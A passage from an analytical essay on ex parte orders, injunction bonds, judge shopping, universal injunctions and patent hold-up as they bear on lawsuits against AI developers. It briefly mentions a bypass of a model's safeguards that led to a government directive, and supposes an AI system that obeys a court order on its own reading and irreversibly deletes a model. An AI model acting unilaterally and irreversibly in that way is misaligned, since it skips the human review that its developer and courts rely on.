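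| | Claimant only | Everyone heard |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hp | $10m | $10m |
| Hd | $5m | $40m |
| P × Hp | $6m | $3m |
| (1 − P) × Hd | $2m | $28m |
| Decision | Grant | Refuse |

Either correction alone would have changed the decision. If P falls to 0.3 but Hd stays at $5 million, the comparison is $3 million against $3.5 million. If P stays at 0.6 but Hd rises to $40 million, it is $6 million against $16 million. Rearranging the inequality shows that the claimant's chance of success must exceed Hd / (Hp + Hd). That threshold rises from about 33 percent to 80 percent once the judge knows about the customers, and the claimant may not know how large the customers' losses would be.

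Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting in the stapler case, objected to reducing a judge's discretion to a formula. Judges can rarely put reliable numbers on any of its terms. Under *Winter*, a claimant with a 30 percent chance would probably fail for that reason alone. The formula still helps show which information a one-sided hearing leaves out and how much it can matter.

### Botnets and the No-IP seizure

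Some claimants do need a court to act before the other side learns of the case. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, often through servers they can replace quickly. In February 2010, a federal court in Virginia granted Microsoft an ex parte order that cut off 277 domain names connected with the Waledac botnet, a large source of spam. Microsoft argued that the operators would move if anyone warned them.

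An earlier episode supports that argument. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose customers included the operators of several botnets. McColo briefly regained a connection a few days later, and the Rustock botnet's operators used those hours to move control of their infected machines to servers in Russia. When Microsoft pursued Rustock in 2011, it got a sealed order and seized servers at several American hosting companies at once. The botnet stopped sending spam.

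The error-cost test favors such orders. The claimant is very likely to win and the operators have no lawful business to lose, so the expected harm from wrongly granting the order is close to zero unless the order also affects innocent people.

Microsoft's action against No-IP in 2014 did affect them. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives a fixed internet name to a device whose numerical address keeps changing, such as a home security camera. Criminals used some of these names to control two families of malware. On June 26 a federal court in Nevada granted Microsoft an ex parte TRO that put 23 of No-IP's domains under its control. Microsoft was supposed to block the more than 18,000 names it had identified as malicious and let all other traffic through.

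The switch took place on June 30, and Microsoft's servers failed to handle the legitimate traffic. No-IP said that about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had restored service the next morning, which No-IP disputed. No-IP had its domains back by July 3, and the companies settled on July 9. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals and that the seizure had caused outages for its customers.

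Microsoft had real evidence of malware, and a researcher at the security company Kaspersky estimated that the seizure disrupted about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups Kaspersky was tracking. But the reason for acting without notice applied to the criminals, not to No-IP, an American company that could be asked in confidence to block particular names. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it. If the judge had heard from No-IP privately, she could have asked how much traffic the domains carried and whether Microsoft's servers could handle it. The order was sensible on paper, since it let innocent users through, but carrying it out caused the harm.

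### The Schedule A suits

The No-IP order was unusual, but in Chicago, ex parte orders against online sellers became routine. These lawsuits are named after "Schedule A", a list of defendants that the claimant files under seal.

Goldman describes a typical case. A brand owner finds listings on an online marketplace that appear to infringe its trademark. It sues dozens or hundreds of unrelated sellers together, using a generic complaint, and obtains an ex parte TRO. It then sends the order to Amazon or another marketplace, which often freezes each seller's whole account, including its cash and products that nobody has challenged. Sellers may not learn of the lawsuit until their accounts are frozen. The brand owner offers to settle, can drop the sellers who fight back, and asks for default judgments against those who never appear. The court may then order the marketplace to pay the judgment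 out of the frozen cash.

The marketplaces have good reasons to do more than the order requires. They risk contempt if they ignore it, and they could be liable for later infringement if they leave a named seller online. Some keep accounts frozen after the temporary restraining order expires. An AI developer facing an order about one dataset or one customer would have similar reasons to restrict more of its service than the judge intended.

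A freeze can be far out of proportion to the claim. NeoMagic, one of the sellers, told an appeals court that a rights owner had frozen more than $300,000 of its money over a single sale of a $4.99 product and demanded $9,500 to release it. In another case, the company that owns the "emoji" trademark sued sellers who used the word to describe products with emoji on them, such as mugs. A judge recognized that the company was claiming too much but still awarded $25,000 against each absent defendant, because none of them had come to court to raise the statutory defense.

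Goldman found 3,217 such cases up to December 2022, 88 percent of them in the Northern District of Illinois. Of the 2,688 with a recorded outcome, 70 percent ended in default judgments and 28 percent in dismissals, so fewer than 2 percent ended any other way, such as a ruling on the merits. In *The “SAD” Scheme*, he has since estimated that there were 7,700 cases and more than 1.5 million defendants by June 2025. The figure for defendants is especially rough. An earlier version assumed that every case had about as many defendants as the emoji company's lawsuits. Taft's *Understanding Schedule A Trademark Litigation*, a law firm's guide, used a narrower search and found about 4,207 trademark cases in the Northern District of Illinois between January 2013 and February 2025.

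These numbers do not show how many of the sellers were innocent, and many defendants may have failed to appear because they were selling counterfeits. Quinn (2026), in *Schedule A Litigation Is Not the Problem*, defends the suits as a response to counterfeiters who keep coming back. Goldman himself accepts that brand owners have trouble finding foreign sellers who hide their identities. He also accepts that it is hard to know how often the suits are legitimate, and a court cannot easily find out when it almost never hears from a defendant.

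Judges began to object more forcefully in 2025. That August, in *Eicher Motors*, Judge John Kness of the Chicago district refused an ex parte TRO and concluded that the Schedule A procedure "should no longer be perpetuated in its present form". Crouch (2025), in *After “Schedule A”*, calls the opinion the most thorough judicial examination of the practice to date. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Judge Kness* (2025) reprints long extracts. The blog is not a neutral source, because Goldman, who runs it, counts 15 citations of his article in the opinion.

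Kness said he had never seen a Schedule A claimant give specific facts showing that each defendant would cause irreparable harm. He added that without hearing from the defendants, a court cannot reliably tell how the order will hurt them. In terms of the error-cost test, the judge does not know Hd. He also said secrecy makes little sense if the aim is to stop sales, because a seller has to receive an order before obeying it. He thought the claimants mainly wanted to freeze money and push defendants into settling. He invited an appeal and said he might be wrong, but Eicher Motors dropped the case.

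Other judges became stricter too. *Schedule A* (Fackrell, 2025), a law professor's review of the year, describes a lawsuit by the owner of the Grumpy Cat brand. Judge Daniel found no competent evidence for the allegation that the sellers would hide assets or destroy evidence, and admitted that the court's past practice might have led lawyers to think such allegations were acceptable. A judge in Tennessee cut an asset freeze from over $4 million to just under $900,000.

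In 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, made default judgments harder to get and keep. In *Liu v. Monthly* it set aside a ruling against online vendors because the trial judge wrongly found that they had sold products to people in Illinois, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Liu v. Monthly* (2026). Later, in *Kangol*, it held that claimants cannot serve defendants in China by email when an international treaty on serving court papers applies. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Limits Email Service on Foreign Defendants* notes that the treaty does not apply if the claimant searched diligently for the seller's address but could not find it. A seller in China has since filed a class action to void thousands of default judgments, as its lawyers announced in Cross-Border Counselor LLP's *Chinese E-Commerce Sellers File Class Action*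 (2026).

Some judges now demand more from claimants at the start of a case. *Standing Order of Judge Gettleman Regarding Procedures in “Schedule A” Litigation* gives them two weeks after filing to justify suing the defendants together and to show jurisdiction over each one. A TRO also normally lasts two weeks, so the requirement protects sellers from a mistaken freeze only if the judge waits for the explanation before granting the TRO. *Judge Kendall Adopts and Enforces a SAD Scheme Standing Order* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the district's chief judge adopted her own standing order in August and has since enforced it.

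Even so, the number of lawsuits kept rising in 2025 and the practice spread beyond Chicago (Moreno, 2026, *Facing Scrutiny, 'Schedule A' Suits Grow Beyond Chicago*). The suits may also have attracted a different kind of abuse. Amazon has challenged court-ordered transfers in more than a dozen cases and says it found videos in which an operator in China describes using lawsuits to release money from frozen accounts (Moreno, 2026, *Amazon Says Chinese Videos Reveal TM Suit Payout Scheme*). Amazon's allegations remain unproven. In one case involving more than $711,000, a judge has set an evidentiary hearing for December (Moreno, 2026, *Ill. Judge Sets Evidence Hearing In Amazon TM Fund Fight*).

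The *Eicher Motors* opinion came more than ten years after the first Schedule A case in Goldman's data, which dates from 2013. During that time, each judge saw a plausible complaint and heard from no opponent, and few defendants had the money or motive to appeal.

### What an injunction bond pays for

An injunction bond should make the claimant bear the cost of a wrongly granted order. Rule 65(c) requires a bond for a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction, in an amount the court considers proper.

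Suppose the competitor in the invented example knows, but the judge does not, that it has a 30 percent chance of winning and that the order would cause $40 million of harm. If it had to cover all of that harm if it lost, it would expect to pay $28 million, and an honest claimant would not pay that to avoid an expected loss of $3 million. A dishonest claimant may value the shutdown itself, say at $15 million in captured customers, but full liability would still deter it. If its liability were limited to a $1 million bond, however, it would expect to lose only $700,000 and would go ahead.

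Bonds have affected claimants' behavior. Goldman describes a Schedule A case in which the judge required a bond of $10,000 for each of 218 defendants, or $2.18 million in total. A bonding company would have charged the claimant a 2 percent premium, about $44,000. The claimant dropped all but five defendants, then sued the other 213 again in a new case before a different judge.

Most bonds are much smaller. NeoMagic said the bond in its case came to less than $130 per defendant. In an ex parte hearing, only the claimant can tell the judge how much the order might cost, and it has a strong incentive to give a low figure. Many courts also treat the bond as optional despite the rule's wording. They waive it or set a nominal amount when the claimant is poor, sues in the public interest or has a very strong case. Fackrell, in *Amending Schedule A*, reports that more judges in the Chicago district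 now require higher bonds for orders that freeze assets.

Courts have good reasons not to require full security from everyone. A nonprofit seeking to stop a dangerous AI system could never afford a bond covering the developer's possible losses, even if its claim were sound. In March 2025 the White House told federal agencies to ask for bonds when people seek injunctions against the government, and critics objected that this would price out people with valid claims. Rule 65(c) exempts the federal government from posting a bond. Florida's rules let a judge waive the bond when the state is the claimant, as it is in the case against OpenAI.

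A small bond also limits what the defendant can recover. The Supreme Court said in *W.R. Grace v. Rubber Workers* (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. Most courts infer that the defendant can recover no more than the bond unless it can also prove wrongdoing such as malicious prosecution. The limit lets an honest claimant, who relied on a judge's decision, know its risk in advance. But the judge sets the amount when she knows least about the harm, so a defendant who discovers larger losses should immediately ask her to raise it.

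The bond also covers only the parties to the case. No-IP's customers had no claim on it, and neither would the hospitals that lost their scheduling software in the hypothetical shutdown. Goldman expects bonds to have little effect on Schedule A cases, because sellers who have settled or left the case are unlikely to claim the money.

### When compliance is immediate

Rule 65(b) works best when the harm from an emergency order builds up slowly, so that a hearing within two weeks can prevent most of it. If an AI system obeys the order at once, all the harm may happen on the first day.

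This changes the result of the error-cost test even on the competitor's own evidence, which put P at 0.6, Hp at $10 million and Hd at $5 million. Suppose the competitor's harm would build up evenly over a year, but the AI company would lose its $5 million as soon as the service stopped, because customers would leave. Refusing a 14-day order would risk 0.6 × $10 million × 14/365, or about $230,000. Granting it would risk 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million. The judge should therefore refuse the order, even though over a full year refusing would risk three times as much as granting.

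In other cases, the claimant faces the immediate harm. If an AI agent is breaking into other companies' computers, a delay of a few hours could be disastrous. Prompt obedience to the order is valuable then, but a judge who has heard only one side may not be able to tell such a case from the competitor's.

Companies usually take some time to comply while their lawyers read the order, ask the judge what it covers and perhaps request a stay, and their engineers work out how to limit the damage. A system that acts on its own reading of an order would skip these steps and any check that the order is genuine. In the June 2026 export-control case, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its model down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Restoring full service took 19 days, by which time a TRO would normally have expired.

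Some orders cannot be undone once carried out, such as the TRO that required OpenAI to hand over the alleged stalker's ChatGPT logs. If an emergency order required an AI system to delete a model and every backup, and the system did so within seconds, the developer could win the hearing and still have no copy to restore.

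## Choosing the court and the judge

When a judge hears only one side, a great deal depends on who the judge is. American law often gives the claimant a choice of court, and in some towns choosing the courthouse also means choosing the judge.

### Where a claimant can sue

The competitor that accuses an AI company of stealing trade secrets needs a court with power over both the subject of the suit and the company. Federal courts can hear only the kinds of case that the Constitution and a federal statute allow, such as those arising under federal law. State courts can hear almost any case, and the Congressional Research Service's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024) notes that they share jurisdiction over most cases that could go to federal court. Federal and state law both protect trade secrets, so the competitor could sue in either system.

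A state's courts have power over a company in any dispute if the company is incorporated or has its headquarters there. Otherwise the claim must be connected with the company's activity in the state, which is easy to show for an AI service with customers in all fifty states. The venue rules, which determine the proper federal district, narrow the choice only a little. By default, a claimant can sue where any defendant resides or where a substantial part of the events took place, and a corporate defendant counts as residing in any district whose courts have power over it.

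The company can try to move the case by removing a state suit to federal court, if a federal court could have heard it, or by asking a federal judge to transfer it to a more convenient district. But removal often fails against the claimants who now sue AI developers. Federal courts can hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so this rule does not help a developer sued by an attorney general. A company also normally cannot use the rule to move a case out of the courts of its own home state. A developer can write a choice of court into its terms of service, but those terms do not bind a competitor, a state government or a bystander harmed by the product.

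Some commentators defend forum shopping as ordinary strategy. The Congressional Research Service compares it to jury selection, in which lawyers look for sympathetic jurors. The comparison is imperfect because both sides can reject jurors, but only the claimant decides where to file.

### Amarillo and other single-judge courthouses

The United States has 94 federal trial districts, many of them split into divisions with their own courthouses. The judges in each district decide how to assign cases. Most districts draw a judge at random, but some draw only from the judges assigned to the courthouse where the claimant filed. If that courthouse has only one judge, the claimant knows who will hear the case.

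In early 2023, the law professor Steve Vladeck counted 27 federal court divisions in Texas, eight of which sent every new civil case to a single judge (*18. The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*). In Amarillo, that judge was Matthew Kacsmaryk. In just over two years, the state of Texas had filed at least 29 challenges to Biden administration policies in federal courts in Texas, including eight in Victoria and seven in Amarillo. It filed none in Austin, where its attorney general has his office. A group challenging federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone incorporated shortly before suing in Amarillo.

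Vladeck later counted at least 46 Texas lawsuits against Biden administration policies, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *One judge, one courthouse* (2024). The plaintiffs filed all of them in courthouses where they had at least a 95 percent chance of drawing a judge appointed by a Republican president. In half of the cases, the plaintiffs were certain to get a particular judge.

Knowing which judge will hear a request can greatly improve the claimant's chances. Suppose a district has ten judges, one of whom has a 60 percent chance of granting a weak request, while each of the others has a 5 percent chance. The claimant's chance of success is 10.5 percent (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5) if the court assigns the judge at random, but 60 percent if the claimant can file in a courthouse where the favorable judge is the only one.

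A defendant can seldom undo a plaintiff's choice of judge. When the Biden administration asked Judge Drew Tipton to transfer one of the Victoria cases, Texas conceded that it had filed there to get him. Tipton refused, largely because the government had not claimed that he was biased. Vladeck thinks bias is the wrong test, because letting a party pick its judge damages the court's appearance of neutrality even if the judge is fair. An AI developer would face the same difficulty, since accusing a judge of bias is much harder than showing that an opponent sought that judge.

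A judge can still rule against the party that chose them. In October 2025, Representative Ronny Jackson and others sued California's secretary of state in Amarillo. In *Judgment*, Kacsmaryk (2025) denied their motions and dismissed the claims for lack of standing. But a favorable order can be useful even if it does not last. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns against judge shopping, points out that claimants can delay a national policy for months before the Supreme Court reverses the order.

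Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, says that liberals and conservatives both try to choose their judges. Vladeck answers that Democratic attorneys general usually sued the first Trump administration in their home courthouses and did not regularly seek out single-judge divisions. But lawyers for civil rights groups did try to choose their judge when they challenged Alabama's ban on gender-affirming care for minors in 2022. They filed in two districts, then dropped the cases after failing to get a judge they thought sympathetic. A panel of federal judges found that the lawyers had purposefully tried to get around the random assignment of judges.

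### The 2024 policy on random assignment

On March 12, 2024, the Judicial Conference, the policymaking body of the federal courts, tried to stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge by filing where only one judge hears cases. Judge Van Tatenhove's memorandum, *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (2024), states that district courts "should apply district-wide assignment" to civil suits that seek to bar or mandate statewide enforcement of a state law or nationwide enforcement of a federal one. The policy also covers suits over executive orders and agency rules, but it is not binding because a federal statute leaves the division of cases to each district.

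The policy does not cover a suit against an AI company. The U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) confirms that districts may keep sending a case to a single-judge division if it does not seek to bar or mandate government action. The Conference's committee reasoned that trying a case in the nearest courthouse matters less when the ruling may affect a whole state or the country. The same reasoning applies to an order to switch off an AI model with customers everywhere. But a district could follow the policy and still let the competitor choose its judge.

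Districts in Virginia, Florida, Indiana, Kentucky and Pennsylvania had adopted the guidance by the autumn of 2024, according to the Anchorage Daily News. The district that includes Amarillo had not. Its judges met on March 27 and agreed to make no changes, Chief Judge David Godbey told Senator Chuck Schumer in a letter reported by the Daily Journal. The Southern District of Texas also declined, and its chief judge, Randy Crane, objected that random assignment could send a judge 400 or 500 miles away for a trial lasting a month or two. Such travel is a real burden in a large state, though a court could avoid much of it by hearing urgent motions by video.

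Some assignments became more concentrated after the policy. Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025) reported that Judge Wes Hendrix would take every case in Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo, where a senior judge had previously heard a third of the civil suits. A U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas order (2025) gives Judge David Counts all cases in Midland-Odessa and Pecos. In Lake Charles, Louisiana, one judge was hearing 90 percent of civil cases and another the remaining 10 percent. A district can therefore avoid having a single-judge division and still leave claimants nearly certain which judge they will get.

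Other courts moved the opposite way. In March 2025 the Eastern District of Texas spread the cases filed in Sherman over six judges instead of two, although The Texas Lawbook reports that the original two still take 33 percent each. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026) divides civil cases in Dallas among ten judges, none of whom takes more than 12 percent. Amarillo is in the same district, so a claimant's odds of getting a particular judge can depend on which of the district's courthouses it files in.

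A small change in Galveston may have deterred judge shopping there. In December 2023 Jeffrey Brown, the only judge there, began requiring claimants to explain their case's connection to Galveston if it was not obvious. Crane said in September 2024 that nobody had filed a case there seeking nationwide relief since the change. Nine months is a short period, and claimants could still file elsewhere.

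A national rule on random assignment looks unlikely. The law professor Amanda Shanor and the Brennan Center have proposed adding minimum standards to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which would bind every district, but Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* describes how the judiciary retreated. Russell Wheeler of the Brookings Institution had expected the courts to respond unevenly. Even with random assignment, a claimant could still try for a different judge, as the Alabama suits showed, because the Federal Rules let a claimant drop a case once, before the defendant answers, and file it again.

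### The arithmetic of repeated suits

Instead of finding one favorable judge, claimants can put the same request before many judges. If each of n independent suits has a chance p of producing an order, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one order is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If claimants file 20 suits, each with an independent 5 percent chance of producing an order, the developer wins all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The claimants therefore have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one order.

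| Chance in each suit | 1 suit | 8 suits | 20 suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 99% |

Judge shopping raises p, and repeated filing raises n. If each suit had a 5 percent chance of producing an order, it would take 18 independent suits to match the 60 percent chance before the friendly judge in the earlier example. The formula measures the developer's exposure regardless of motive, so it applies equally to honest claimants, such as the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. It also counts an order that a higher court stays the next day the same as one that lasts for years.

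Real lawsuits are seldom fully independent, because judges read the same statutes and each other's opinions. Suppose a legal theory is equally likely to be hopeless everywhere or to have a 10 percent chance in each court. The average chance per suit is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one order in 20 suits falls from 64 to 44 percent. If all the judges always agreed, the chance of at least one order would stay at 5 percent however many suits the claimants filed.

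Precedent creates much of this dependence. After the Ninth Circuit's August ruling for Perplexity, another retailer would be unlikely to win in California with Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking statute. A federal court in Texas could still accept that reading, because one circuit's decisions do not bind courts in other circuits. A Supreme Court ruling on the statute would settle the question nationwide, but it would not bind Iowa's courts on the meaning of Iowa's consumer protection law.

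Preclusion, the rule against fighting the same case twice, stops a claimant who has lost a final judgment from trying again elsewhere, but it generally does not stop a new claimant. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), an aircraft enthusiast sued for government records about an old airplane and lost, and his friend then sued for the same records. The Supreme Court held that the first loss did not automatically bar the friend, who had not been a party to that case. Preclusion can also work against a defendant. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a company that loses a fully litigated issue to one claimant may be unable to contest it against the next. Judges can refuse to apply preclusion against a defendant when it would be unfair, for example if the company had won the same issue in earlier cases. A ruling on a preliminary injunction usually has neither effect, because it is not final.

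If related federal suits are pending in several districts, a judicial panel can consolidate them before one judge for all pretrial proceedings, which would normally include requests for preliminary injunctions. Twenty suits then produce closer to one decision than twenty. However, the panel has no power over cases in state court, and no equivalent body can combine cases from different states' courts.

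The formula is therefore most accurate when different claimants sue in different state courts under different state laws. The attorneys general and nonprofits now suing AI developers roughly fit this description, but their suits rely on much of the same evidence, so one embarrassing disclosure by a developer could raise p in all of them.

### The dispute over universal injunctions

The damage from one bad order depends on how far it reaches. American judges have argued about this mainly in cases about universal injunctions, which bar a government from applying a rule to anyone, including people who never sued. One such order is enough to block a federal policy, so the government has to defeat every request to keep the policy fully in force. If there are n requests and each independently has probability p of succeeding, the government's chance of defeating them all is (1 − p)ⁿ.

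The law professor Samuel Bray made the leading case against national injunctions in *Multiple Chancellors* (2017). American judges inherited the power to grant injunctions from the English Court of Chancery, and Bray found nothing like a national injunction in that court's early practice. The closest precedent was the bill of peace, which settled a claim shared by a small, defined group, such as a landlord's tenants. England also had only one chancellor, so claimants couldn't choose their judge. A system with hundreds of trial judges lets them choose and can produce conflicting orders. Bray proposed that an injunction should protect the claimant from the defendant and leave others to bring their own suits.

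Mila Sohoni, another law professor, defends universal orders by pointing to a 1913 case in which the Supreme Court temporarily stopped the government from enforcing a newspaper law against the publisher who sued and "other newspaper publishers". Bray replies that the government had already promised not to enforce the law during the case. During the New Deal of the 1930s, judges sometimes issued more than a thousand separate injunctions against a single provision. Bray can cite this as evidence that courts managed without universal orders, but it also shows how much duplicate litigation the narrower rule requires.

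The practical defense is about people who cannot sue. A poor family may not find a lawyer before an unlawful policy harms it, and the government could keep applying the policy to everyone who has not sued. Some judges also consider uniform treatment essential in immigration cases. These arguments are strongest when the policy is clearly unlawful, which is hard to know at the start of a case.

The Justice Department and a 2024 study in the *Harvard Law Review* both counted universal injunctions against the federal government. Their totals differ because the term has no agreed definition. The study also recorded which president had appointed each judge.

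| President | Justice Department's count | *Harvard Law Review*'s count | Issued by appointees of the other party (*Harvard Law Review*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Obama | 19 or 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Trump, first term | 55 by early 2020 | 64 | 59 |
| Biden, to the end of 2023 | – | 14 | 14 |

Judges appointed by presidents of the other party issued 83 of the 96 orders in the *Harvard Law Review*'s count, or 86 percent. Partisan judging could produce this pattern, as could claimants filing where they expect a friendly hearing, and the figures can't separate the two. They also omit requests that judges refused. The pace rose again in 2025, when courts issued about 25 universal injunctions in the first hundred days of Trump's second term, according to a figure later cited by the Supreme Court. Few of these orders may have come from single-judge divisions. In The Volokh Conspiracy's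 *How Many Judges Sit In Single Judge Divisions?*, the law professor Josh Blackman recalls asking a judge who supported the random-assignment policy how many judges in such divisions had issued national injunctions, and the judge could name two.

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 27, 2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789. Three district judges had blocked an executive order denying citizenship to children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a judge may give each claimant "complete relief" but no more. A pregnant woman who sued would have complete relief if the government recognized her child as a citizen. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the government could keep violating the Constitution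 against people who had not sued. The Court did not decide whether the executive order was lawful.

### Class actions and vacated rules after CASA

Challengers quickly found other ways to get broad relief. On the day of the ruling, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a class action in New Hampshire on behalf of the affected children. In a class action, a few people represent everyone with the same claim. Judge Joseph Laplante provisionally certified the class on July 10 and barred the government from applying the executive order to class members, so the order stayed blocked across the country. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Barbara*, and held the order unconstitutional. The broad orders had thus protected people from an unlawful policy, which supports the defenders, but the class action did so without a universal injunction.

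A class action has safeguards that the universal injunction lacked. The judge must find that the members share a common question and that the representatives will protect their interests. A final judgment also binds the whole class even if it loses, so the government does not have to keep winning against new claimants. These safeguards are weaker when a judge certifies a class provisionally, because that happens quickly and before any final judgment. Justice Samuel Alito warned in *CASA* that loosely defined classes could bring back universal injunctions under another name.

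States can also seek broad relief for themselves. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a nationwide block on the citizenship order. It reasoned that people move between states, so a narrower injunction would not have fully protected the states that sued.

The Court left open another route, called vacatur. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and many judges understand this to mean cancelling a rule for everyone. Five days after *CASA*, Judge Randolph Moss in Washington both certified a class and set aside the agency guidance that carried out Trump's ban on asylum claims at the southern border. The appeals court suspended part of his ruling a month later.

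After *CASA*, an AI developer that persuades a federal judge to block a state's AI law should normally get protection only for itself. To block the law for the whole industry, it could try a class action or have a trade association sue on behalf of its members. If a federal agency ever issues binding safety rules for AI, one court might still vacate them for every developer.

### Why CASA does little for an AI developer

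*CASA* limits whom a federal court may protect from the defendant. A developer facing an injunction usually worries instead about how much of its business it must stop to protect the person who sued. Barrett gave the example of a man whose neighbor plays loud music at night. The judge can give him complete relief only by ordering the neighbor to turn the music down, which also spares the rest of the street the noise. That order is not the kind of universal injunction *CASA* forbids, because it gives the man no more than he needs.

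Many orders against AI companies would work the same way. A company that trains one model for users worldwide cannot stop training it for only one claimant. If a judge finds that the claimant needs the training stopped, *CASA* allows that order, even though it affects every user. Other orders can be limited to one person. In April 2026, the San Francisco judge locked one man's ChatGPT account without affecting other users.

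*CASA* does help the AI company a little, because it repeats an older rule that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than is necessary to give the plaintiff complete relief. The company could argue that filtering its model's answers would protect the competitor's secrets as well as a shutdown would.

The decision also does not control state courts, because it interprets the powers that Congress gave federal judges. It does not affect Florida's motion against OpenAI or the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court grant an injunction whose main purpose is to protect the general public, including people who did not sue.

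An order that formally covers only some users can stop a service for everyone. The June 2026 export-control directive did this, although it came from the executive branch, not a court. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the company released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply.

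Timing also contributed to the wider shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately, when the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer in this position breaks the order if it lets in one prohibited user, but it can comply by shutting out everyone, at the expense of revenue and goodwill. Harsher penalties and shorter deadlines give it more reason to switch everything off.

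A partial order does not always lead to a total shutdown. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about a month and kept it running elsewhere. OpenAI could estimate where its users were, whereas Anthropic could not tell its users' citizenship. The risk of a total shutdown therefore depends on whether the developer can identify the people the order covers. Accounts are easy to identify, locations are fairly easy, and ages are harder. The difficulty of identifying ages would matter in Florida, where the state wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT.

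A court might have handled the Anthropic case better. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, whereas a federal judge would have had to comply with Rule 65(d). Anthropic could also have asked the judge for time to build a nationality check, or for permission to keep serving customers whose citizenship it could confirm. But if the judge had issued an emergency order without notice, the models would have been off before the judge heard either request.

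The government restored access in stages, approving the use of Mythos 5 by a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifting the controls on both models on June 30. Before then, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, to stop the bypass that had prompted the directive. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it first took the models away from everyone and then contributed to a lasting change in how Fable 5 treats all its users, including Americans.

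## Lawsuits used as bargaining pressure

A claimant that finds a favorable court may profit from the threat of an injunction without ever obtaining one. If stopping a product would cost the defendant far more than the claim is worth, the defendant may pay more than the claim's value to remove the risk. Lawyers and economists call this hold-up. Most of the evidence comes from patent law, where an injunction over one small patented feature can stop the sale of a whole product.

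### The BlackBerry settlement

In the early 2000s the Canadian company Research In Motion (RIM) sold the BlackBerry, a handheld device for reading email. NTP, a small Virginia firm that held patents on wireless email, sued RIM in federal court in Richmond. In 2002 a jury found that RIM had infringed five of the patents. IEEE Spectrum's *RIM v. NTP, Yet Again* reports that the judge increased the damages for willful infringement and banned the BlackBerry system from the American market, but suspended the ban while RIM appealed. The judgment came to about $54 million.

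The appeals court upheld only part of the verdict and sent the case back, so NTP had to ask for a new injunction. The Supreme Court declined to hear RIM's appeal on January 23, 2006, according to SCOTUSblog's *BlackBerry settles patent case*. By then the US Patent and Trademark Office was reexamining NTP's patents and had started to reject their claims, but Judge James Spencer would not wait for the office to finish. At a hearing in late February he lost patience with RIM and urged it to settle (MCPmag's *BlackBerry Patent Battle Ends with $612.5 Million Settlement* (2006)). A week later, RIM paid NTP $612.5 million to settle the case.

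The settlement was more than eleven times the judgment, but it also bought a permanent license for all of RIM's products, while the judgment paid only for past infringement (Daily Dose of IP (2006)). Even so, the threat of a shutdown clearly raised the price. RIM had more than four million subscribers, including members of Congress. Its shares rose 19 percent in after-hours trading on news of the payment (Associated Press' *Shutdown of BlackBerry system averted* (2006)), so investors had apparently feared something worse. Unenumerated's *BlackBerry settlement* (2006), a legal commentator's blog post, estimated that RIM would have paid far more if the judge had already granted the new injunction and the Patent Office had not cast doubt on the patents.

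NTP did not abuse the court, because it persuaded a jury and openly asked for an order that judges at the time granted almost automatically. But a claimant with a much weaker case could also have used the threat of such an order.

### How the threat sets the price

Suppose a patent owner sues a company over a feature worth $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of winning. If the court could only award damages, the company would expect to lose $0.6 million. If the court would also halt the product, costing the company $50 million, the company's expected loss would rise by 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million, though the halt would bring the patent owner nothing directly.

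Leaving aside legal fees, any settlement between $0.6 million and $15.6 million is better for both sides than a trial followed by a halt. If they settle at the midpoint, the company pays $8.1 million, more than thirteen times the expected damages. The expected payment is the same if they wait for the verdict. A winning patent owner could collect $2 million in damages and sell its injunction back for half of the $50 million, for a total of $27 million, and a 30 percent chance of that is worth $8.1 million.

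The law professor Mark Lemley and the economist Carl Shapiro developed this reasoning into a formal model, which Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, set out for a product sold in many units. It has six variables:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
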